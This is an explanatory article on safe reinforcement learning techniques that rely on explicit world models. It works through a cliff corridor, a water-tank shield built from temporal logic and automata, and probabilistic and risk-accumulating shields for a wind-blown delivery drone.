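# Safety techniques that require an agent to have an explicit world model

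## What a world model is and when a safety technique needs one

In artificial intelligence, a world model is anything that can predict what would follow from an action without anyone taking the action. It can be a page of rules written by an engineer, a simulator, or a neural network trained on recordings. Several safety techniques for artificial agents depend on one. Some block an action when the model predicts that it would lead to a crash. Others keep a learning robot away from places it could never leave, or penalise it for closing off options. Some safety techniques use no world model and rely only on past experience.

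*Business World Model* (2026) traces the idea of a world model to the symbolic planners of the early 1970s. Fikes and Nilsson described each action as an operator with preconditions and effects, so that planning became a search through predicted changes of state. Proposals for learned models followed later in the century. The term now also covers video generators, learned simulators and other systems. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", since on some readings even a plain rule for choosing actions contains a world model. Safety work needs a narrower sense, which a toy example can illustrate.

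### A corridor that ends in a cliff

A robot is in a corridor of six cells, numbered from left to right, with a cliff beyond cell 6. Cell 1 holds a charger, and cell 7 is the foot of the cliff. Between cells 3 and 2 is a step that the robot can roll down, going left, but cannot climb. Cells 5 and 6 are sloping ice, where the robot slides one cell to the right whichever way it turns its wheels. The robot starts in cell 4 and can drive left or right. It loses 1 point for each move, except that reaching the charger earns 10 points and going over the cliff loses 100. Either of those ends the run.

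The robot is the *agent*, the cell it occupies is the *state*, driving left or right is an *action*, and the points are the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the corridor, every transition probability is 0 or 1, and γ is 1, so later points count in full.

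Reinforcement learning is the business of finding a good policy from rewards. A *model-free* agent does it without keeping any record of where actions lead. Many such agents store a *Q-function*, one number for each pair of state and action:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

This is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following policy π. A *model-based* agent has a learned or given predictor of the next state, and uses it to train or to choose actions. For the corridor, one small table holds both a world model, in the columns of next cells, and the Q-function of the best policy, in the columns of values.

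| Cell | Left leads to | Right leads to | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (charger) | 2 (the step blocks it) | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | −102 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | −101 | −101 |
| 6 | 7 (fall) | 7 (fall) | −100 | −100 |

Q-learning, the textbook model-free method, fills in the value columns by trial. After each move, it shifts the stored value towards the reward received plus the best value stored for the state where the agent landed. Suppose all values start at zero and each new value replaces the old one. The value of driving right from cell 4 then reaches −102 on the fifth fall at the earliest. It takes two falls to mark both actions in cell 6 as bad and two more to do the same for cell 5, so the loss reaches cell 4 only on the next trip. Methods that pass the loss of a whole run back at once need only one fall. Neither kind of method can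 learn this value without a fall if its only data come from the robot's own moves in this corridor.

A model-based robot in cell 4 that already has the columns of next cells can look up that moving right leads to 5, then 6, then 7, so it doesn't have to fall to discover the edge. If it had to fill in those columns from its own moves, it would discover the edge the same way the Q-learner does.

In most teaching examples, falls have minor consequences. In the well-known one that Packt's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control* reproduces, a step off the cliff loses the agent 100 points and returns it to the start. Outside a training program, somebody has to carry the robot back up, and it may not survive the fall. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark with an adjustable trap, measured what happens without a reset. As the trap became harder to leave, all the reset-free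 and safety-oriented model-free learners ended up stuck in it, including some that learn a separate recovery behaviour to escape, while learners that the set-up kept returning to the start stayed stable. A recovery behaviour cannot free the agent once the trap pulls harder than its motors can push. Both the trap and the teaching example's reset are artificial, but a real cliff is closer to the trap.

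### What makes a model explicit

Moerland and colleagues define a model as something that "can be queried in any preferred order of state-action pairs". Q-learning can't do this because it learns by acting in the world, so it has to try each action from the state its last action led to. A world model is explicit in the sense that matters for safety if one can give it any starting state and any sequence of actions and get back the states that would follow.

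Platt's *Planning and Learning* distinguishes two kinds of world model, distribution models and sample models. A distribution model lists every possible next state with its probability. A sample model, which is what most simulators are, produces one possible outcome per run. The difference matters when the danger is rare. If a move ends in a fall once in a thousand tries, a hundred simulated runs will show no falls about nine times in ten.

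A Q-function does not keep this detail. A value of −102 could mean a fall or a harmless detour of 102 moves. If there were a prize of 200 points at the foot of the cliff, the value of driving right from cell 4 would become +98, though the robot would still end up smashed. The prize would not change the columns of next cells. Safety critics, which are learned scores of how likely or how near failure is, keep safety separate from reward, but they also return a summary rather than the steps behind it.

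A neural network trained as a Q-function outputs a number for every state, visited or not, so it also gives estimates for actions nobody has taken. Those estimates can be wrong, as can a learned model's predictions about unvisited states, but the two rest on different evidence. Every ordinary move provides evidence about transitions. A robot that has slid across a frozen puddle in a yard has gathered data on how wheels behave on ice, and a model fitted to those data has some chance of being right about cell 5. The puddle's *value*, however, was fine, so a Q-function that carried it over to cell 5 would be badly wrong until losses from the cliff corrected it.

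A more serious challenge to the distinction is theoretical. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a world model encoded in its policy, whether or not anyone built one in. Their proof is a recipe for extracting it. Offer the agent a choice between two goals: that over n tries of action a in state s it lands in s′ at most k times, or that it does so more than k times. A competent agent's first move goes towards the likelier goal, and the k at which its choice flips gives away the transition probability P. If the agent's success rate on goals with up to n sub-goals is at least 1 − δ times the best attainable, the error of the estimate is at most

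$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error shrank roughly as the formula predicts, even though the trained agents failed some goals completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomise and to settings where part of the state is hidden.

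The result is less useful for safety than its title suggests. Someone still has to extract the model before using it to check anything, and the theorem shows only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it to plan. The bound is also loose for rare events. With n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the estimated probability of a one-in-a-hundred slip can be off by two in a hundred, so an agent that has never noticed the slip could still satisfy the bound. The worst limitation here is that both proofs assume every state can be reached from every other. The extraction depends on this assumption because the agent has to return to s and try again many times, and it can't return from cell 5. The corridor violates the assumption at the ice and at the step, so the guarantee doesn't hold in the kind of world where a safety technique most needs a model.

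### Why the edge is too late

Cell 7 is a *failure state*, meaning the harm has happened. Cells 5 and 6 are *irrecoverable* as *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) defines the term: the robot is undamaged, but no sequence of actions will keep it from falling. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the kerb, which cannot avoid a collision even with full braking. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if failure is certain within k steps, so cell 6 is 1-irrecoverable and cell 5 is 2-irrecoverable. Once someone has chosen the failure states, the dynamics alone determine which other states are irrecoverable, however capable the agent is. Cells 1 to 4 form the *safe set*.

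A rule that forbids only the step into cell 7 has no effect until the robot is in cell 6, where both actions break it. The useful rule forbids driving right in cell 4, even though that move immediately leaves the robot undamaged on a patch of ice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge.

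The prediction must reach far enough ahead to show the failure. From cell 4, the first two predicted steps show the robot upright in cells 5 and 6, and only the third shows the fall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* therefore has to assume that failure always follows within some fixed number of steps after the agent enters irrecoverable territory. That number is 2 here. With fifty cells of ice it would be 50, and a planner with a *horizon* of ten steps, meaning that it predicts only ten steps ahead, would let the robot drive on.

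Terminology varies a good deal. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that authors use "safe states" inconsistently, and itself classes a robot that can no longer avoid falling but has not yet hit the floor as safe but "unviable". Suppose the ice grips one time in ten, and the robot can then drive back. A fall from cell 6 is now likely but not inevitable, so the cell would no longer count as irrecoverable under a definition written for a world without chance. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, would still call it "dangerous", because the surroundings *could* force a failure whatever the agent does. For safety, it is better to use the cautious definition, under which a state is irrecoverable if no available behaviour is certain to avoid failure.

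Rolling down the step between cells 3 and 2 is an *irreversible change*, because the robot can never get back to cell 3. But it does no harm, and it is on the only route to the charger. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) observes that nobody would mind an irreversible transition if what follows is as rewarding as what came before. (It reserves "irrecoverable" for tasks where this is not so, which differs from how the word is used above.) Driving onto the ice is also irreversible, so a technique that penalises irreversible changes will penalise both the harmless step and the ice unless it has some other way of telling them apart.

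### When a technique needs a model

Safety techniques differ in whether they need to know what an action will do before the agent takes it, possibly in a state the agent has never visited. Taking away points after each fall doesn't require this knowledge, since the fall itself supplies the information. Blocking the first drive onto the ice does require it, as does any promise that the agent will stay out of failure states *while it learns*. Alshiekh and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on safe exploration, state that an agent can avoid ever visiting undesirable states only if it has knowledge from outside.

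A safety technique can require a world model even when the agent itself has none. A planning agent has its own model, which it uses in cell 4 to simulate both actions and reject the one that ends in a fall. But the model can also be in a component attached to the agent, such as a shield, which blocks or replaces actions that the model predicts will lead out of the safe set. The agent behind the shield can be an ordinary Q-learner. Or the model can be used only in training. Zhu distinguishes planning with a model at decision time from using the model to generate simulated experience for a policy to learn from. In the second case, the robot falls off a simulated cliff as many times as it needs to learn, and the policy that later controls the real robot consists of the resulting habits and contains no predictor. Where the model is located matters when the world changes. If the ice spreads to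 cell 4, an engineer can correct a single entry in an attached model (left from cell 4 now leads to 5), whereas the trained policy has to be retrained in the simulator.

A model can be written by hand, provided by a simulator, or learned from data, regardless of where it sits. For a hand-written model, somebody has to know about the ice and write it down. Alshiekh and colleagues need only a coarse model, with far fewer states than the real system, provided it is conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real system can do. A simulator may contain much finer detail, but it typically yields samples rather than a list of everything possible. A model learned from data needs the least advance knowledge but the most experience, which somebody has to gather without going over the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026)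 combines a learned model with an attached shield. The model puts an uncertainty band around each forecast, and the shield checks whether a backup controller could, with high probability, still return the system to a known safe region within a set number of steps.

None of these origins guarantees that a model is correct. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its world model. If the table wrongly listed cell 4 as the result of driving left in cell 5, every calculation based on the table would treat the first patch of ice as safe, and a shield built from it would let the robot drive onto the ice.

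## A water tank: a shield computed from a hand-written model

In the corridor, a reader can find the irrecoverable cells by reading down the table. Most tasks are too large for that, so a program has to find the irrecoverable states. Alshiekh and colleagues' running example, a water tank, is small enough that a reader can follow the program's steps by hand.

The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inlet valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand. A model-free learner can only open or close the valve, and it has to find out by trial which levels use little energy.

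The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The controller therefore has to plan several seconds ahead, because if the tank is nearly full a second after the valve opens, the controller cannot close the valve yet.

### Where the limits of 93 and 4 litres come from

Counting in whole litres is easiest, and *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano et al., 2022) does this when it reuses the tank. The safe levels are then 1 to 99 litres.

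Suppose the controller opens the valve at 93 litres. In the worst case, 2 litres a second flow in and nothing flows out, so after three seconds the tank holds 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 litres. The controller can then close the valve, and the level cannot rise further. If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, the tank reaches 100 litres after three seconds in the worst case. A shield therefore has to block opening above 93 litres.

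The lower limit restricts when the valve can close. Once it closes, the tank can lose 1 litre a second for three seconds. From 4 litres the tank falls to 1 at worst, and the controller can reopen the valve in time, since an open valve lets in at least as much as can flow out. From 3 litres the tank could run dry. So the shield has to keep an open valve open until the tank holds 4 litres. If the valve is already closed and free to move, the shield has to force it open only at 1 litre, when another second of outflow could empty the tank.

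### From the rules to a shield

The designers first write down what must always hold, in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100) \\
& \wedge\; G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big) \\
& \wedge\; G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open}\big)
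\end{aligned}
$$

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second. The second line requires that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. All of these are *safety* properties, meaning that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The tank is eventually half full" is not a safety property, because after any finite number of steps the tank could still become half full.

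A standard translation turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. At each step, the automaton reads the valve setting and water level and moves to an error state if they break a rule. It needs six other states to track the valve: closed and free to open, open for one second, open for two seconds, open and free to close, closed for one second, and closed for two seconds.

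The world model is a second automaton, the *abstraction*. It divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre and lists where the level can be a second later. The level can stay the same, rise by up to 2 litres if the valve is open, or fall by up to 1 litre if it is closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities and nothing about the heater. Because it has to be conservative, it may allow movements that the real tank never makes.

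Combining the two automata gives 6 × 100 = 600 states. Alshiekh and colleagues add an error state, for broken rules, and a "paradise" state, for water that moves in a way the abstraction rules out, which makes 602. A second tank with its own valve would turn the original 600 states into 360,000. They treat the result as a *safety game* in which the controller picks the valve setting and the environment picks how the water moves, within the limits of the abstraction. The controller wins if play never reaches the error state. The real environment isn't an adversary, but a strategy that wins against every possible opponent also covers the worst case.

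A program then works backwards from failure, using a procedure that Könighofer and colleagues describe. It starts with the set of failure states and adds every state where, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond with a move into the set. It repeats this step until it finds no more states to add. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game.

When the tank has 1 litre left and the valve has been closed for two seconds, the valve has to stay closed for another second. That could empty the tank, so the first round adds this state. The second round adds the state with 2 litres left and the valve closed for one second, because it can lead to the first. Near the top, the first round adds the states with 98 or 99 litres and a valve that still has to stay open, and the second adds those with 96 or 97 litres and a valve that has been open for one second. A third round adds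 nothing. Nine of the states between 1 and 99 litres are irrecoverable, and the rest form the safe set.

The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the system in the safe set W:

$$\lambda(g, l) = \{a \mid \delta(g, l, a) \in W\}$$

Here g is the current state of the game, l is the latest observation, and δ gives the next state. For the tank, this becomes:

| Valve | Irrecoverable levels (litres) | What the shield allows |
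|---|---|---|
| Closed, free to open | none | open at 1; either at 2–93; close at 94–99 |
| Open for one second | 96–99 | open |
| Open for two seconds | 98–99 | open |
| Open, free to close | none | open at 1–3; either at 4–97; close at 98–99 |
| Closed for one second | 1–2 | close |
| Closed for two seconds | 1 | close |

The program computes the limits of 93 and 4 from the flow rates and the three-second rule. With a five-second rule, the same program would return 89 and 6.

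A safe set doesn't always exist. In a 7-litre tank with the three-second rule, opening the valve at any level could cause an overflow, and never opening it would let the tank run dry. Könighofer and colleagues point out that no shield is possible in such a case, and that the practical answer is to relax the requirements. Shortening the rule to two seconds would be enough here.

### Before the learner or after it

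Alshiekh and colleagues put the shield in one of two places. In *preemptive* shielding, the shield comes before the learner and, at each step, gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. With the valve closed and 95 litres in the tank, the list contains only "close". The learner is effectively in a different MDP without the unsafe actions.

In *post-posed* shielding, the shield acts after the learner. The learner can pick any action, and the shield passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. With two valve settings, the replacement is always the other setting. In tasks with more actions, the learner can submit a ranking, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action.

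A list of allowed actions leaves the final choice to the learner, but the learning algorithm has to be able to accept a list. Correcting the learner's choice works with any algorithm, even with a finished policy that no longer learns. But correction muddles the feedback, and in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) warn that it can bias what the agent learns. If the learner picks "open" at 95 litres and the shield keeps the valve closed, the reward that follows results from "close". Alshiekh and colleagues therefore update the value of "close", and offer two options for the rejected action, punishing it or giving it the same reward.

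They also show that any learner that can reach its best policy in an ordinary MDP can still do so behind a shield, provided it sees the shield's state as well as the tank's. A learner that sees only that the tank holds 50 litres cannot tell whether the valve is free to move, so the same choice will sometimes take effect and sometimes not.

The shield has to stay on after training. If the rejected action gets the same reward as its replacement, the learner credits "open" at 95 litres with the reward for "close", so the two look equally good and the final policy may well choose "open". The shield corrects that choice, but without it the tank may overflow. Punishing the rejected action makes "open" look worse, but Alshiekh and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions. A learner that chooses from a list of allowed actions has never tried "open" at 95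 litres, so it has no evidence against it.

### What the proofs guarantee, and when they lapse

The first proof establishes *correctness*, which means that whatever the learner does, the learner, shield and tank together never break the specification, and the shield always leaves at least one action available. The tank starts in the safe set. From every state in that set, some action keeps the system there however the water moves, and the shield permits only such actions. The system therefore never leaves the safe set, which contains no failures. The proof does not depend on how the learner works, so it holds from the first step of training, when the learner chooses more or less at random.

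The second proof shows that the shield blocks an action only if it has to, a property called *minimal interference*. For any blocked action, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and that gives every movement the abstraction permits some chance of happening. In that MDP, allowing the action would create a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove. The designers know only the abstraction, so they cannot rule out that the real tank behaves like this MDP.

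"Minimal" here is relative to the abstraction. If the real inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres a second, the shield would still forbid opening the valve at 95 litres, even though doing so would be harmless. The shield also ignores how likely the worst case is. In Waga and colleagues' version of the tank, an open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres each second with equal probability, and 0 or 1 litre flows out with equal probability. Opening the valve at 94 litres then causes an overflow only if 2 litres flow in and none flows out for three seconds in a row, which has a 1 in 64 chance. Probabilistic shields can allow small risks like this.

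Both proofs assume that the real tank does only what the abstraction allows. This assumption is built into the definition of the states that count as safe for the controller when the program solves the game:

$$F^{g} = (F \times Q_{\mathcal{M}}) \cup (Q \times (Q_{\mathcal{M}} \setminus F_{\mathcal{M}}))$$

Q and Q_M are the states of the specification automaton and the abstraction, and F and F_M are their non-error states. The first part of the formula covers states in which no rule has been broken. The second covers states in which the *abstraction* is in error because the water has moved in a way it rules out. These states are merged into "paradise" and count as won even if the tank is overflowing. Otherwise, the environment could win from any level by breaking the abstraction and filling the tank in one second, and no safe set would exist.

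Suppose the pressure in the supply pipe rises and 3 litres a second flow in. The learner opens the valve at 93 litres, which the shield permits. A second later the level is 96, a jump that the abstraction doesn't allow, so the game enters the paradise state. Every action counts as winning there, so the shield no longer blocks any. Closing the valve at once would prevent an overflow, but if the learner leaves it open, the tank overflows within two more seconds.

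Entering the paradise state proves that the abstraction is wrong, so an engineer could at least have it trigger a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues recommend predefined fallbacks, such as braking or landing, for systems that end up outside the safe set.

Some errors would never set off the alarm. If the level sensor reads 2 litres too low, the learner can open the valve at a true level of 95 while the sensor shows 93. The tank can then overflow during the third second even though every reading is consistent with the abstraction. Könighofer and colleagues similarly point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot make a vision system label objects correctly.

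### What happened in the learning experiments

If the abstraction is right, the proofs already imply that there will be no violations, so the experiments are more informative about whether a shield helps or hinders learning. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues built a simulator in which energy use has several local minima, which are levels where energy use seems lowest until the learner tries levels further away. They computed a post-posed shield in less than a second. They trained two model-free methods, Q-learning and the closely related SARSA, with and without the shield, over 1,000 episodes in the version published in 2018. All four learners found the best policy, and the shielded ones needed significantly less time.

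Alshiekh and colleagues tested heavier penalties for failure as an alternative to a shield. In their 9 × 9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The unshielded learner with a large penalty never earned as much reward as the shielded learner or the ordinary unshielded learner.

In a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, only the learner that submitted a ranking of three actions, and was not punished for actions the shield rejected, found the best route. The other shielded learners settled on worse routes. Ranking also speeds up learning, because the learner can update up to four values at once after a single rejection.

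A simulated car learned to drive round a block using a deep Q-network, a Q-function stored in a neural network. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented violations without changing the learner's performance. In a Pac-Man maze, the shielded player cleared the game from the first episode onwards.

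These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The abstraction in the grid worlds was exact, the tank's simulator followed the same description as its shield, and no experiment gave a learner a shield with a wrong abstraction. Könighofer and colleagues also caution that shields can slow learning, because visiting unsafe states sometimes helps an agent understand its task.

### Whose model it is

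The learner controlling the tank has no world model. The shield keeps the tank safe using a model that its designers wrote before training began. This division of labour is sensible because the designers know the flow rates but not the heater's energy use, which the learner can discover safely. However, training doesn't improve the safety guarantee. If the designers set the maximum inflow at 2 litres a second and it is really 3, the shield will still permit opening the valve at 93 litres, no matter how many times the tank has overflowed.

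Writing the model is also the hard part in practice. Pranger and Könighofer built software that connects shields to standard training libraries, but users still have to supply a model of the environment, normally written in a specialised modelling language that many people who train agents don't know. The software can generate the model automatically for a family of small grid worlds because the definition of each grid world already contains its rules, but a real tank has no such definition.

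Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the need for a model is the main drawback of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the state, something has to specify the states in which the action is unsafe. A timer could enforce the tank's three-second rule without a model of the water, because that rule concerns only the valve. But opening the valve is harmless at 50 litres and dangerous at 95, and a timer cannot distinguish the two. An engineer who fits a cut-off at 90 litres instead of a shield also relies on a model, because 90 litres is safe only if the tank fills slowly enough.

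The argument is convincing if the shield must guarantee no violations from the first action. If some violations are acceptable, the model can be built during training. Waga and colleagues had a program infer an automaton from the learner's own experience and update the shield as training went on. The program merges situations that have led to similar outcomes, so the shield can block an action that resembles an earlier failure even if the learner has never tried it. The shield permits actions about which it has no evidence, because otherwise the learner could not explore. It significantly reduced the number of undesired events, but it cannot prevent the first ones. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also estimates the model during training, but its model includes probabilities.

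## A drone in wind: shields with risk thresholds and learned probabilities

The tank's shield blocks any action that could lead to an overflow, however unlikely. A shield that strict can close off every short route for a drone flying between buildings in gusty wind. Könighofer and colleagues use a delivery drone to demonstrate a *probabilistic shield*, which blocks an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold the designers choose.

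The drone has to carry a package across a grid without hitting a building. Each cell has its own wind direction, and there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes the drone that way. Unlike the tank's model, the drone's model includes these probabilities.

### Computing the risk of a move

Let x_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a crash within h steps, starting from cell s and flying as safely as possible. It is 1 if the drone has already crashed. For every other cell, x_0(s) is 0, and

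$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s')$$

A program computes x_1 from x_0, then x_2 from x_1, and so on, in time that grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps. The shield permits action a in cell s if

$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s') \le \varepsilon$$

where ε is the threshold.

Suppose the drone flies past a building for the length of one cell, with the wind blowing towards the wall. If it flies right beside the wall, a single gust makes it crash, so the risk is the 5% chance of a gust. If it flies one cell further out, it crashes only if one gust pushes it next to the wall and a second pushes it in, so the risk is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. A threshold of 3% blocks the closer path and permits the farther one, while a threshold of zero blocks both. Flying right beside the wall for two cells would raise the risk to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

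The drone's shield looks 20 steps ahead. With an unlimited horizon, even a tiny recurring risk would eventually lead to a crash, so the shield would be almost as strict as the tank's. Könighofer and colleagues suggest matching the horizon to the length of the mission, the battery life or the time an emergency procedure takes.

A horizon can also be too short, as in the corridor with fifty cells of ice. In one test in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road gives more reward, but the agent risks slipping into failure. With horizons of 75 steps or fewer, the agent learned to take that road and failed in 40.1% of episodes, while with a horizon of 100 steps it took the safe road and never failed.

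### What the thresholds did to the drone

Könighofer and colleagues trained the drone with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05, and also without a shield. Lower thresholds resulted in fewer crashes during training. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield or with a threshold of 0, which allowed no risk.

The unshielded drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high crash risk. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With a threshold of zero, it flew around a building, which lowered its final reward. The two looser shields probably helped because they removed the worst routes from the search and left most of the others available. On a map with a shorter detour, the zero threshold would have lowered the reward less.

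A gust can also carry the drone to a cell where every available move exceeds the threshold. The shield then needs a fallback, such as permitting only the least risky move. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing each action with the safest one available, so at least one action is always permitted. In most of the paper's experiments, on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, agents trained with the shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents that had never had one. This happened even when the shield had penalised them for blocked actions, so a probabilistic shield, like the tank's, has to stay on after training.

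### A small risk taken again and again

These shields assess each move without counting the risks the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues show the consequence with a four-step example. At each step, the agent can take a cautious action, which is always safe, or a risky one, which has a 10% chance of failure. The chance of failure over the whole run is also limited to 10%, so the agent can take at most one risky action.

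At the first step, the shield permits the risky action, because the total risk stays at 10% if the agent is cautious from then on. The same reasoning applies at each later step the agent survives to reach, so the shield permits the risky action every time. An agent that always takes it fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

With a threshold of 3%, more than 3% of deliveries can therefore end in a crash. If a delivery took 20 moves and each carried a 3% risk of a crash, about 46% of deliveries would end in one.

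Könighofer and colleagues consider two alternatives. A shield could forbid the risky action altogether. This works in the example, but in other tasks it can leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist. A shield could instead permit the risky action only if the agent hasn't taken it before. This keeps the agent within the limit, but such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict the agent because of past risks that did no harm. Könighofer and colleagues keep the simpler shield and accept that an agent can exceed the limit.

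### Keeping account of past risk

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that a perfect repair is impossible. The tank's shield keeps every learner safe and interferes only as much as it has to. But when the risk limit is strictly between 0 and 1, some tasks have no shield that can both keep every agent within the limit and leave alone every agent that already respects it.

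Their proof uses a small example that can be pictured as two rooms. A coin toss sends the agent to the left or right room, each of which has a safe door and a deadly door. The limit is a 50% chance of death. An agent that would take the deadly door in only one room, whether left or right, stays within the limit. To avoid blocking either kind of agent, the shield must permit the deadly door in both rooms, but then an agent that always takes it is certain to die. The shield's decision depends only on the room the agent is in, while the total risk also depends on what the agent would have done in the other.

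Heck and colleagues therefore offer several imperfect shields that take the past into account. Their *optimistic* shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(\text{path to } s_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

V_min(s) is the lowest achievable probability of failure from state s, and Q_min(s, a) is the lowest achievable after taking action a there. The difference, Q_min(s, a) − V_min(s), is the risk the action adds. The shield permits an action as long as the total added risk does not exceed the limit on failure probability minus V_min at the starting state.

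In the four-step example, the first risky action adds 0.1 and uses up the allowance. A second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. In the two-room example, the deadly door adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in either room. The allowance covers that, so the shield permits it in both. The shield calculates the risk in each room as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the other.

The *pessimistic* shield uses the opposite assumption, that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It allows a risky action only after the agent has taken enough cautious ones. This shield always keeps the agent within the limit but often blocks harmless behaviour.

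A *saturated* shield also respects the limit, but allowing any further policy would break the limit. A task usually has many saturated shields. In the two rooms, one permits the deadly door only on the left, and another only on the right. The table shows what happens to an agent that always attempts the risky action.

| Shield | Four steps, limit 10% | Two rooms, limit 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold | risky every time: 34% | blocks the deadly door in both: 0% |
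| Optimistic | risky at the first step only: 10% | permits it in both: 100% |
| Pessimistic | risky at the last step only: 10% | blocks it in both: 0% |
| Saturated (one example) | risky at the first step only: 10% | permits it in one: 50% |

A program can approach a saturated shield by starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions and going through a log of the agent's choices. It permits a logged choice if even the most dangerous agent that could then pass the shield would respect the limit. An online version does this between episodes, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it in the next episode. Adding choices in the middle of an episode would break the guarantee, because the agent would get permission for the deadly door in whichever room the coin sent it to.

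Heck and colleagues tested the shields on their own drone-delivery model, using an agent that ignored safety and crashed 24% of the time. They set the crash limit at 20%. A simple shield without memory blocked nothing, so the crash rate stayed at 24%. A shield like the tank's prevented all crashes but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. The shield built from a log allowed 66% and kept the crash rate at the 20% limit.

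The online shield, which remembers the past, used about 430 MB of extra memory on this model, compared with about 2 MB for the simple shields, and handled roughly 700 checks a second instead of 2,700. In most tests, the shields built from logs needed up to 40,000 steps of data before they permitted nearly as much as they ever would. The order of the log also matters, because a useless choice added early can use up allowed risk that a useful one needs later. Heck and colleagues assume that the designers know every transition probability in the MDP.

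### Estimating the probabilities during training

A drone's designers may know that the wind can push it east, but not how often. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* is meant for this situation. It requires a complete list of states and the possible results of each action, but not the probabilities of those results. A Q-learner trains as usual while a program counts how often each action leads to each result. By default, the program updates its probability estimates and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

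The estimates are ranges rather than single numbers. One version of the method uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the true probability lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the frequency observed in n tries, except with probability δ. With δ = 0.001, the margin after 1,000 tries is about 6 percentage points, which is more than the 5% chance of a gust. After 20,000 tries it is still about 1.4 points. The default version narrows its ranges faster but gives no such guarantee.

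A *robust* shield uses the unfavourable end of each range, and an *optimistic* shield uses the favourable end (Heck and colleagues use "optimistic" in a different sense). If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic shield permits it.

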